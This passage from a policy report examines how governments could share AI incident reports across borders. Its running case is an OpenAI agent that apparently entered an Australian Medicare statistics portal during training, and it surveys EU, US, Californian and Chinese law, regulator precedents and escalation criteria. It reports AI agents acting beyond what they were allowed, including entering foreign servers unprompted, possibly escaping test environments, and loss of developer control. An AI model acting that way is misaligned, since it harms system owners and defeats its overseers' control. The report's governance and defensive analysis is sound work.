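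The federal government could warn another country through its embassies, alliances and intelligence partners, but companies choose whether to report to it. The agencies' practices are the only American rules or guidance on AI incidents that call for contacting affected parties in general, and they make no exception for foreign ones. They would have called for OpenAI to coordinate with Services Australia, but the agencies published them five weeks after OpenAI's email, and nobody can enforce them.

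## Whether a government may pass a company's report abroad

The chance *s* that the home state passes a company's report on to the affected state depends on whether the law permits sharing, whether any rule requires it, and whether the home state wants to share.

The legal answer also depends on what the government sends. Confidentiality law restricts a developer's full report, which may contain trade secrets, much more than it restricts a warning. A warning to Services Australia would have needed little more than the server's address, the date, and how the agent got in.

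### The European Union

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, criminal proceedings and national security, among other things. Article 55 applies the same duty to information the AI Office receives from providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities.

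Paragraph 5 of Article 78 allows the Commission and the member states to give confidential information to countries outside the EU on four conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It complies with the relevant international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is a regulatory authority.
- The two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

It is unclear whether the Commission or any member state has made such an arrangement for AI. Even with one, the third condition might prevent the AI Office from sending confidential details to the people who could have fixed the portal, because neither Services Australia nor the Australian Cyber Security Centre regulates AI companies.

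Paragraph 4 may offer a way around this. It leaves intact the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The AI Office could argue that this covers a warning to Australia. But the paragraph only preserves powers that exist elsewhere, and paragraph 5 would have little purpose if authorities could already send confidential material to any country.

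The AI Office would find it easier to justify sending a warning abroad if it left out the confidential material. A weakness in an Australian server is not OpenAI's trade secret. OpenAI might still object that its agent's involvement was confidential business information, so the warning might have to omit the company's name.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus left Article 78 unchanged but added a rule on sharing inside the EU. When a developer reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system built on its own model, the AI Office must promptly inform the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the harm is in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority under this rule.

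The same regulation gives the AI Office new powers to investigate such systems, and says the office may use information it collects through those powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act is meant to protect people in the EU, so securing an Australian server may not be one of those purposes. The limit does not obviously apply to incident reports, which companies file under a different article.

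### California

Under SB 53, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send a developer's incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Before sending a report, the two offices must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

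That silence may or may not forbid sharing. Courts often read a list of permitted recipients as excluding everyone else, and a state agency has only the powers the law gives it. But SB 53 does not expressly ban telling others. The California Legislature also found that timely reporting was essential to keep "public authorities" informed of emerging risks, and did not limit that phrase to American authorities.

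The restrictive reading seems stronger, because the legislature told officials to be careful even with the recipients it had named. A cautious official would send the report to the federal government and let it decide whether to pass the report to Australia.

The exemption from public-records requests lets the Office refuse a journalist's request for a report, but does not by itself stop the Office from volunteering the report to somebody. Volunteering it could end the exemption, though, because under California's public-records law an agency that gives an exempt record to a member of the public generally loses the exemption. The law makes an exception for a governmental agency that agrees to keep the material confidential, but the exception does not mention foreign agencies.

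### The federal government

No federal statute covers passing AI incident reports abroad, and the White House accord of September left the industry to regulate itself, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A federal official who received a report would therefore have to consult two general laws on business information.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain company information they obtained through their work, including trade secrets, processes and operations, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An employee who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. The word "operations" is broad, and could well cover an account of how OpenAI trains and supervises its agents.

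An agency can supply the missing authorisation itself by issuing a regulation that permits disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that such a regulation can authorise disclosure if Congress gave the agency the power to make it and the agency followed the proper procedure. Without such a regulation or another statute that authorises disclosure, officials have to judge for themselves how much they can safely tell a foreign government.

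The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that the Act's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The exemption therefore does not prohibit an agency from sending such information to Australia. An agency may still worry that showing a document to one outsider will make it harder to refuse others. Australia could not obtain the document by requesting it from the NSA under the Act, which bars US intelligence agencies from releasing records in response to requests from foreign governments.

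The company's consent would remove most of these difficulties. An agency could use its reporting form to ask the developer for advance permission to warn any foreign body whose systems are at risk. OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse in the Medicare case, since it eventually told Services Australia itself, but a developer that expected prosecution abroad might well refuse.

If an agency classifies the report, it must also follow the rules on releasing secrets to foreign governments. In practice, these rules favour close allies with secure channels.

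### China

Chinese law restricts what companies and researchers may send abroad. Rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. Those who discover flaws may not share information about undisclosed ones with foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the affected product. The Data Security Law, which took effect the same day, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

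If a Chinese developer's agent had entered the Medicare portal through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the developer could have told the foreign company that made the software, but apparently not the Australian agency using it. The developer would also have needed approval before sending its logs to the Australian Federal Police.

These rules bind companies and researchers, so the Chinese government could still warn Australia. But they prevent a developer from telling a foreign victim much of what it otherwise might, so more depends on what the government chooses to do.

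### Is any government obliged to share?

None of these laws requires a government to warn a foreign state. Article 78 and SB 53 both use the word "may". The nuclear convention and the Health Regulations would apply only if an AI incident were also a radiation accident or a danger to public health.

General international law might require a government to warn other states of a danger. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have warned the ships. The Court relied partly on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

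In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts adopted similar language for computer networks, but as a voluntary norm. Governments still disagree about whether a binding version exists. To use the argument in the Medicare case, Australia would have had to show that the break-in violated its rights, that the agent operated from American territory, and that the US government knew. A filed report would be good evidence of knowledge, so a government that receives one and does nothing takes on some legal risk.

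A duty would also need an office to carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for advanced AI. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found evident gaps in how countries exchange information about risks. It used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed confidential channels between intelligence agencies.

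### How the drug regulator made sharing lawful

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds confidential data from drug companies that foreign regulators need. Its default rule treats a communication to a foreign official like one to any member of the public. Under that rule, an FDA official who sends a foreign colleague a confidential file risks having to release it to everyone.

In November 1993 the FDA created an exception for information on the safety, effectiveness and quality of products, as The Pink Sheet's *CONFIDENTIAL INFORMATION RELEASE MAY REQUIRE WRITTEN AUTHORIZATION* reported at the time. The rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), works as follows:

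1. The foreign agency must do a job comparable to the FDA's. It states in writing that it has legal authority to protect confidential commercial information from public release.
2. It also promises in writing not to release the information unless the company permits it or the FDA confirms that the information is no longer confidential.
3. The FDA then needs a ground for sharing. The company's written consent is enough. Without consent, the FDA can determine that sharing would serve public health because the foreign government would learn about a product's safety, efficacy or quality. A separate ground covers foreign scientists who visit the FDA.
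4. The FDA generally leaves out trade secrets about manufacturing methods, unless the company has agreed in writing to share them.
5. Once the FDA has shared the information, it can still withhold it from the public.

A senior official has to approve the disclosure. The FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) delegates this power to listed officials, who can approve a single disclosure or a series. The rule was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

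The public-health ground makes the rule useful for warnings, because a company with a dangerous product cannot simply refuse consent and so stop the FDA from telling a foreign regulator. The rule also lets the FDA keep confidential the trade secrets that foreign regulators voluntarily send it.

The rule allows the FDA to share information but never requires it to. The conditions are stricter for international organisations, which, according to the FDA's *Information Disclosure to Foreign Governments*, may receive confidential commercial information only if the company that submitted it consents. If an AI agency copied that restriction, a company could stop the agency from sending confidential details to a central body modelled on the IAEA or WHO.

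If an American agency had had an equivalent rule for AI, and OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to it in August, the agency would first have had to choose an Australian counterpart. Australia had no obvious one. The Cyber Security Centre could probably have made the best use of the report, but a rule that required a counterpart with the same regulatory job might have excluded it.

Australia would also have had to promise confidentiality. A government that answers to a parliament can promise to resist a request for documents but may not be able to guarantee that they stay confidential. An American official who remembered the messages that Gallagher tabled in November might send less information next time.

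### How securities regulators share evidence

Insider trading cases often involve accounts in several countries. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, adopted a memorandum on exchanging evidence in such cases. Well over 100 regulators have since signed it.

Before a regulator can join the memorandum, it must answer a questionnaire about its powers, and a group of existing members checks whether its national law lets it obtain the necessary records and pass them on. The memorandum does not override national law, so some countries had to change their statutes before their regulators could join. In the United States, Congress had already let the Securities and Exchange Commission investigate on behalf of foreign regulators and had protected the documents those regulators supplied from public release.

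To use the memorandum, a regulator writes to its foreign counterpart, describes the suspected misconduct and explains what it needs. The counterpart collects the bank records, trading records or witness statements and sends them. The requesting regulator may use them for the purposes in its request and for related enforcement, and must otherwise keep them confidential. Members can refuse requests for a few listed reasons, including the public interest and essential national interests. Requests rose from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

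The memorandum is not legally binding. It probably works because regulators use it constantly, and a regulator that regularly refuses requests can expect little help with its own.

| | Drug rule | Securities memorandum | AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to share | A regulation written for the purpose | National laws that members must have before they join | Article 78 in the EU; no dedicated rule in the United States |
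| Counterpart abroad | A drug regulator | A securities regulator that members have screened | Often no AI regulator |
| Confidentiality | A written commitment from the recipient | Standard terms for all members | No standard terms |
| Who usually starts | The FDA or the foreign regulator | The regulator that needs evidence | The home state, because the affected state may not know of the incident |

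The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix by copying these schemes. A securities regulator can ask for records because it has already seen a suspicious trade at home. Services Australia had seen nothing, so a right to ask would not have helped it. The memorandum encourages members to volunteer useful information, but an AI scheme would have to rely on volunteered information for much of its work.

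Both schemes also cover information that regulators can require from companies. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds its data, and a securities regulator can demand trading records. An American AI agency that relies on voluntary reports has to consider whether companies will keep reporting once it sends their reports abroad.

### Why a home state might keep a report to itself

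A government may want to protect a valuable company. A report that reaches Australia could lead to fines, criminal charges or lost contracts there, while Australians get most of the benefit of the warning. Officials in Washington link AI safety to commercial interests. In December, Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, described cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to "America's commercial leadership" and to national security. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he also called on the companies to act in the best interest of the world.

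A report can also have intelligence value, because a spy agency could exploit the same weakness that puts a foreign server's owner at risk. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, officials weigh defence and intelligence needs, commercial interests and relations with other countries. If OpenAI's agent had entered a rival government's network, the case for withholding the report would have been much stronger than it was for Medicare statistics.

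Companies can also report less to their own government if they dislike having their reports sent abroad. In the earlier illustration, companies detect 60% of incidents, the home state learns of 30% and the affected state learns of 12%. If the home state instead promised to pass on every report, the affected state would learn of more incidents than before as long as companies still reported more than 20% of what they detected, since 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12. But at 20%, the home state would learn of only 12% of incidents, down from 30%.

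The main reason to share anyway is to receive warnings in return. Suppose that two allies warn each other every year. For one of them, sending warnings costs *c* a year and receiving them is worth *b*. If it stops sending, the other stops from the following year. Let δ be the weight that the government gives to next year compared with this one. Sharing indefinitely is worth (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ). If the government stops now, it saves *c* but gets only this year's *b*. Sharing is therefore better when

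(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ) > *b*, which simplifies to *c* < δ*b*.

With δ = 0.9 and *b* = 10, the government accepts costs of up to 9. These invented figures illustrate why the exchange may be fragile for AI. The companies behind the known incidents of 2026 are American, so the United States would send many more warnings than it received. If the ally's warnings were worth only 1 a year, the United States would accept costs of only up to 0.9.

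An ally can also reciprocate in other ways. Australia and Britain belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada and New Zealand. If that wider cooperation were worth another 9 a year and depended on honest warnings, the acceptable loss would return to 9. But no member is likely to suspend the partnership over one withheld report, so the limit would be between 9 and what it would be without the partnership. A country with no such partnership has less to offer and should expect fewer warnings.

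A home state also has to consider what happens if its silence becomes public. If the US government had known of the Medicare breach for the same four weeks as OpenAI, Albanese would have directed much of his public criticism at an ally.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a recent case, information from American AI companies reached a foreign government through the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

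Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the companies' talks with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in the summer. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. Officials asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

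On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

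*Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office also agreed publicly with the American assessment. The companies had told the US government, which had told Britain, and Britain could give its own public advice a day after the NSA's warning.

It is unknown how long Britain waited to hear about the weaknesses. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies are withholding exact timelines of their discoveries, and published accounts give no date for the briefing. If the US government learned of the weaknesses in the summer, Britain could have heard within days or only in late November.

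The case is also weak evidence about AI incidents. The models found flaws that had always been in the mathematics. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a model misbehaved or that anyone suffered a break-in, so the discovery would not count as an incident under this report's definitions. The two companies could present it as responsible research, whereas a report about an agent that broke into a ministry would be far more embarrassing.

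The United States also had its own reason to share, because it uses the same cryptography and needed its agencies and companies to replace it. Axios reported that the companies' disclosures led the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the open server was an Australian problem, and the US government could have ignored it with little harm to the United States.

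Secrecy caused fewer difficulties than it would in most incidents, because network operators could start moving to the new encryption without knowing which algorithms were weak or how the models had found the flaws. Services Australia, by contrast, could not have fixed its portal with only a general warning that some government servers were vulnerable.

Countries without a classified briefing had to rely on public statements, which were confusing. On 2 December the NSA issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to Caputo and colleagues, even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

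It is not publicly known whether the NSA briefed governments other than Britain's. American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and each additional government that receives the details is another place to steal them from. This is a reasonable argument for briefing few governments, but it leaves the excluded countries knowing the least.

### If OpenAI had told only one government

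Suppose OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to a single authority on 12 August, when it had documented the breach, and had never emailed Services Australia.

If OpenAI had told only California, Australia would probably have received nothing directly. The breach very probably was not a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have been reporting voluntarily. SB 53's list of recipients and its public-records exemption cover only reports of critical safety incidents, so neither would have applied to a report of a lesser event. An Australian might have been able to obtain the report with a public-records request, unless another exemption applied, but nobody in Australia would have known to ask. Australia would most realistically have heard about the breach if the Office of Emergency Services had called a federal agency and that agency had called Australia.

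The AI Office in Brussels would have had fewer reasons to stay silent, since it had no European company to protect. Without a confidentiality arrangement, it could not safely have forwarded OpenAI's report, but it might have sent a short message saying that an AI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, perhaps without naming the developer. Services Australia's staff could then have started strengthening the portal sooner than they did, and used the date to find the relevant logs. The AI Office might have needed OpenAI's consent to share how the agent got in.

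The US government could have sent the most information. The NSA works closely with the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The Five Eyes already issue joint public warnings about AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* describes a joint statement in June that urged leaders to prepare for attacks within months, though it named no AI companies. A message through those channels would have reached the Cyber Security Centre directly, and would have arrived before OpenAI's email if the US government had taken less than 29 days to send it.

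The US government would have had some reason to send Australia the report, since Australia is an ally and a portal of aggregate health statistics has little intelligence value. But it would also have known that an American company might face prosecution there, and no law would have required it to share the report.

If the warning had been classified, the Australians would normally have needed American permission to pass it on. The Cyber Security Centre might have been able to tell Services Australia which weakness to fix but not who had found it. Albanese might have known whose agent had entered the portal but not been allowed to tell the public.

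## How an affected state can learn without the home government

A government that relies on the developer's home state learns only what that state is willing and able to share. It can also try to get the information from the company, outsiders who notice the damage, employees, or an international body.

### A reporting duty in the affected state's own law

An affected state can make foreign developers report to its own authorities, as the EU has done. Few others have done this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts 27 operative provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, in a sample that leaves out the United States and China. To be enforceable, such a provision needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen of the 27 have no such consequence, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. None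 of the provisions outside the EU puts a binding duty on the company that built the model.

Eight of the provisions use a channel that a government had built for something else, such as financial crime or data breaches. South Korea's guidelines, for example, ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells the bodies that report to it to include suspected uses of generative AI and deepfakes. An existing channel already has staff and a known address. But unless the government adapts the reporting criteria, as Israel did, an AI incident may not require a report if it involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. As far as anyone has reported, the Medicare breach involved none of these.

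India has the shortest deadline in the survey. Organisations there must report listed cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours of noticing them, and the list now includes AI-assisted exploitation. This duty does not fall on the model's developer, so a case like Medicare's in India would still have depended on OpenAI's email. The rule could have sped up reporting after the email was found. Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre four days after finding it. A six-hour deadline would have expired on the first evening, if an unconfirmed tip counts as noticing an incident.

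China's duties on AI providers mainly concern content. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), generative AI providers that detect illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, fix the problem and inform the authorities. Deepfake services must also keep records and report to the internet regulator. The generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to an American AI agent that entered a Chinese server during a training run. The Chinese government would depend on the server's operator to notice the intrusion.

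Australia plans a broader duty. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a law due in parliament in 2027 would cover "all frontier AI companies operating in Australia", and a new regulator would enforce it. Companies would have to notify the government of incidents quickly, maintain security controls throughout development and let outsiders evaluate their models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments among the requirements.

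The Australian review asked the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). This would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, which is roughly an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. The Medicare breach would easily fit that description, though it fell far short of California's threshold. But the government has not published a bill, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

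### Companies with no office in the country

An Australian regulator can put pressure on OpenAI because OpenAI wants to do business in the country. A developer that sells nothing there might not count as "operating in Australia", although its agents can reach Australian servers just as easily. Parliament could instead base the reporting duty on where an incident has its effects. Australia's computer-crime offences already apply to conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia.

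Collecting a fine is harder because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, and California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes them. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that EU law did not apply to it. Other European regulators had already fined the company without much effect on its conduct, and the Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.

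To get information from a developer without the home government's help, an affected state has to use whatever the developer wants from it as leverage. This does not work on a developer that wants nothing from the country. The state can demand a local representative, exclude the developer from public contracts or block its service, though blocking also hurts local customers. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach also increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals, which matter to developers looking for computing power.

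### Duties that follow the company across borders

A state can also require a company to report what it has done in other countries. In 1999 Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia and some other countries, a year before the recall in the United States, where regulators eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths. Under a law Congress passed in response in 2000, a car maker must tell the American regulator within five working days when it decides, or a foreign government orders it, to conduct a safety recall abroad of vehicles identical or substantially similar to those it sells in the United States. Drug companies must similarly tell the FDA within 15 days about serious, unexpected side effects that occur anywhere in the world.

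Under both rules the company hands over its own information, so the regulator needs no help from the foreign government and no confidentiality arrangement with it.

An AI version could require any developer with users in Australia to send the Australian regulator a copy of each incident report it files elsewhere. This would add little work, since the report already exists. But the regulator would receive nothing if no other country required a report, and a home state could forbid the company to share one. Limiting the duty to "substantially similar" models would also be a mistake, because the agent in the Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

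Under such a rule, Australia would have received OpenAI's report to the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. That report might not have mentioned the Medicare breach, which OpenAI may not yet have found, but it would have given Australian officials a reason to ask whether OpenAI's agents had entered any Australian systems. From 12 August, OpenAI would have known that they had.

### Victims, testers and researchers

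Outsiders can discover incidents that the company has missed. In the earlier illustration, companies detected 60% of incidents, so an affected state relying on them could learn of at most 60%. If outsiders independently noticed one incident in five, the maximum would rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%.

Some of these outsiders work for governments. According to the survey of twenty jurisdictions, Britain's AI Security Institute ran ten evaluations in which it recorded 19 events where agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The British government learned of these from its own staff. But the institute has no statutory powers and tests only the models that companies choose to submit, so it would not have seen an internal training run at OpenAI. Private evaluators also depend on the developers' permission, and some complain that they need weeks with a model but get only days.

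For models whose weights anyone can download, outsiders may be the only source of incident information, because the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which could include businesses that build or run agents based on a model. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang also want to make reporting cheaper and to have reporters document their conflicts of interest.

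Someone also has to receive and check reports from outsiders. In 2024, *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described incident databases as relying mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers for data entry and irregular donations. A database run that way is useful to researchers but has nobody on duty to alert a ministry. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend setting up links in advance with bodies that already look for hostile campaigns, because some influence operations leave no signal in any developer's systems.

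The Medicare breach went unnoticed by everyone outside OpenAI for 83 days, so this route can fail completely when the damage is small.

### Employees

After OpenAI's security team documented the breach, several people there presumably knew about it for the next 29 days. Any of them could have told Australia, at some risk to their job.

SB 53 protects some of these people. It bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

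The California law helps a foreign government very little, because it protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues but does not mention foreign officials. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high, so an employee who reported the Medicare breach would probably have had to rely on some other law. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a federal, state or local official, but it also leaves out foreign officials.

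Australia could open its own secure channel and promise to protect the names of employees who use it, but it could not stop an employer in California from dismissing or suing them. An employee who took the safer course of telling the attorney general would be giving the information to the home state instead. A frustrated employee might also go to a journalist before anyone has fixed the weakness.

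### An international body that takes reports from anyone

On 10 February 2003 ProMED, an email service about disease outbreaks, published a doctor's question about rumoured deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. The next day the Chinese government told WHO of about 300 cases of the disease later called SARS. Other rumours had already reached WHO, so the email was probably not the only reason for the disclosure, but public questions made it harder for the government to stay silent. The International Health Regulations later gave WHO explicit authority to act on unofficial reports.

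An international body for AI could accept a report from a victim, a research group or an employee, check whether it was plausible, and warn the affected state. Verification would be harder than for WHO, which can question a government that has a duty to reply. The AI body would have to ask the developer, a private company that would not have to answer unless national law required it. The body would also receive hoaxes, and perhaps false reports planted by a rival company or state.

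Companies could also use a body that keeps a current list of contacts. OpenAI had evidently not worked out whom to tell in the Australian government. Such a body could have forwarded OpenAI's message to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 10 September, five days before the Centre heard of the incident.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated incident reporting and joint response, so that one country's findings help protect others. They also found gaps in cross-border exercises, which are the easiest way to find out that a contact list is out of date.

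### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 deals with the rules in the EU and the American states. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions
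5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours for candid, early reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring most of the known incidents of 2026 within the law. GovAI notes that, according to Californian officials, even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold. But none of the seven would send a report to a foreign government, so they would improve what the home government knows without changing what it shares with other states.

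**Independent investigation.** OpenAI let an outside evaluator, METR, investigate the Hugging Face attack. GovAI says such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but thinks their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Aviation shows how an affected state could take part. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may each send a representative. Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have investigated the Medicare breach with an American representative present. But the evidence was in OpenAI's logs, which Australian investigators could have obtained only through American law or with OpenAI's consent. Because an investigation starts after the first warning, it would mainly help other countries by uncovering incidents that nobody has reported yet.

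A victim that can tell whose agent broke in does not have to wait for the developer to disclose the intrusion. The developer's network could, for example, add a cryptographic signature to every web request its agents send, though GovAI's summary does not prescribe a method. The website would record the signature, and its owner would check it against a public key to identify the developer. A technical standard for signing web requests has existed since 2024. With such signatures, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI's agents immediately.

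The equipment that adds the signature has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that escapes its test environment might otherwise send unsigned requests. Criminals who run downloaded models will not sign anything. Somebody also has to monitor the signatures, which would otherwise sit unread in a log. If Services Australia had set an alarm for signed agents that requested non-public files, it might have known of the breach on 19 June.

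OpenAI found the Medicare breach about 54 days after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would never have found it. Victims need old records too, since the intrusion was already 84 days old when Services Australia's staff opened the email. The EU makes providers of high-risk systems keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but that rule would not have covered OpenAI's experimental model. Keeping every log would be expensive, and records of what people ask a model raise privacy problems. A law could require longer storage only for records of what agents do outside the company's own network, which an investigator would want first.

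### Which incidents should cross a border

When a government does receive a report, it has to decide whether other countries need to hear about it. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a loss of control by the developer? If so, the assessor escalates it at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
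4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does the harm reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure other systems or countries may share?

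The criteria have three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | AI-assisted state espionage; mass-produced sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a cluster of Russian influence campaigns; poisoning of model data |
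| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; misaligned behaviour by an autonomous agent |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; a failure to escalate a credible warning sign |

The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, but were harder to apply to the deepfakes and the psychological harm. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. No single image was serious enough to escalate, but Criterion 4 allowed the assessors to treat the images as one incident, which they judged severe. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm on their quantified scale, though both reached level 3 in several. Two of the five escalations therefore depended on the assessors' judgment of the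 overall harm, and a stricter team might have escalated only three incidents.

The Medicare breach was not among the ten cases tested. It meets the first two criteria, and an agent that enters a foreign server unprompted could count as a loss of control, which would mean immediate escalation. But the test's misaligned agent, which Gomez and colleagues classed under loss of control, led only to an alert, so assessors may interpret the loss-of-control condition narrowly. It seems the breach would have led to at least an alert, because it revealed a failure that other countries could expect to face.

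Thresholds also have to be usable on the first day. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for financial firms, where the criteria include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or affects two member states. A firm's staff can usually check these against their own records, but it is harder for a developer to tell whether an agent has infringed laws that protect fundamental rights.

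### Notices between Washington and Beijing

If an American company's agent broke into a ministry in Beijing, Chinese officials might well assume that the US government had sent it. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated policy memo, is meant to prevent that kind of mistake. Each government would tell the other, through existing secure contact points, about any AI incident that

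- killed or seriously harmed more than one person
- caused losses above $200,000, or
- seriously breached critical infrastructure or disrupted it for over an hour.

The notice would describe the model, the failure, its impact, whether anyone had contained it, and what would happen next. The financial threshold is one five-thousandth of California's. Because the two governments distrust each other, the memo makes reporting voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

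The 48-hour deadline runs from the incident, which would make it impossible to meet when a developer takes eight weeks to notice a breach. Starting the deadline when the government learns of the incident would make more sense. A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports, but companies may resist showing their failures to foreign competitors.

There is a precedent for notices between rivals. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Failing to report such an accident could have started a war, so both had a strong reason to comply. A government would have a similar reason to report an AI agent out of control in a rival's military network, but much less reason to report one in a statistics portal. For the notice to help, the recipient would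 also have to believe it, and a government that had sent the agent deliberately could claim it was an accident.

### What each measure would have done for Australia

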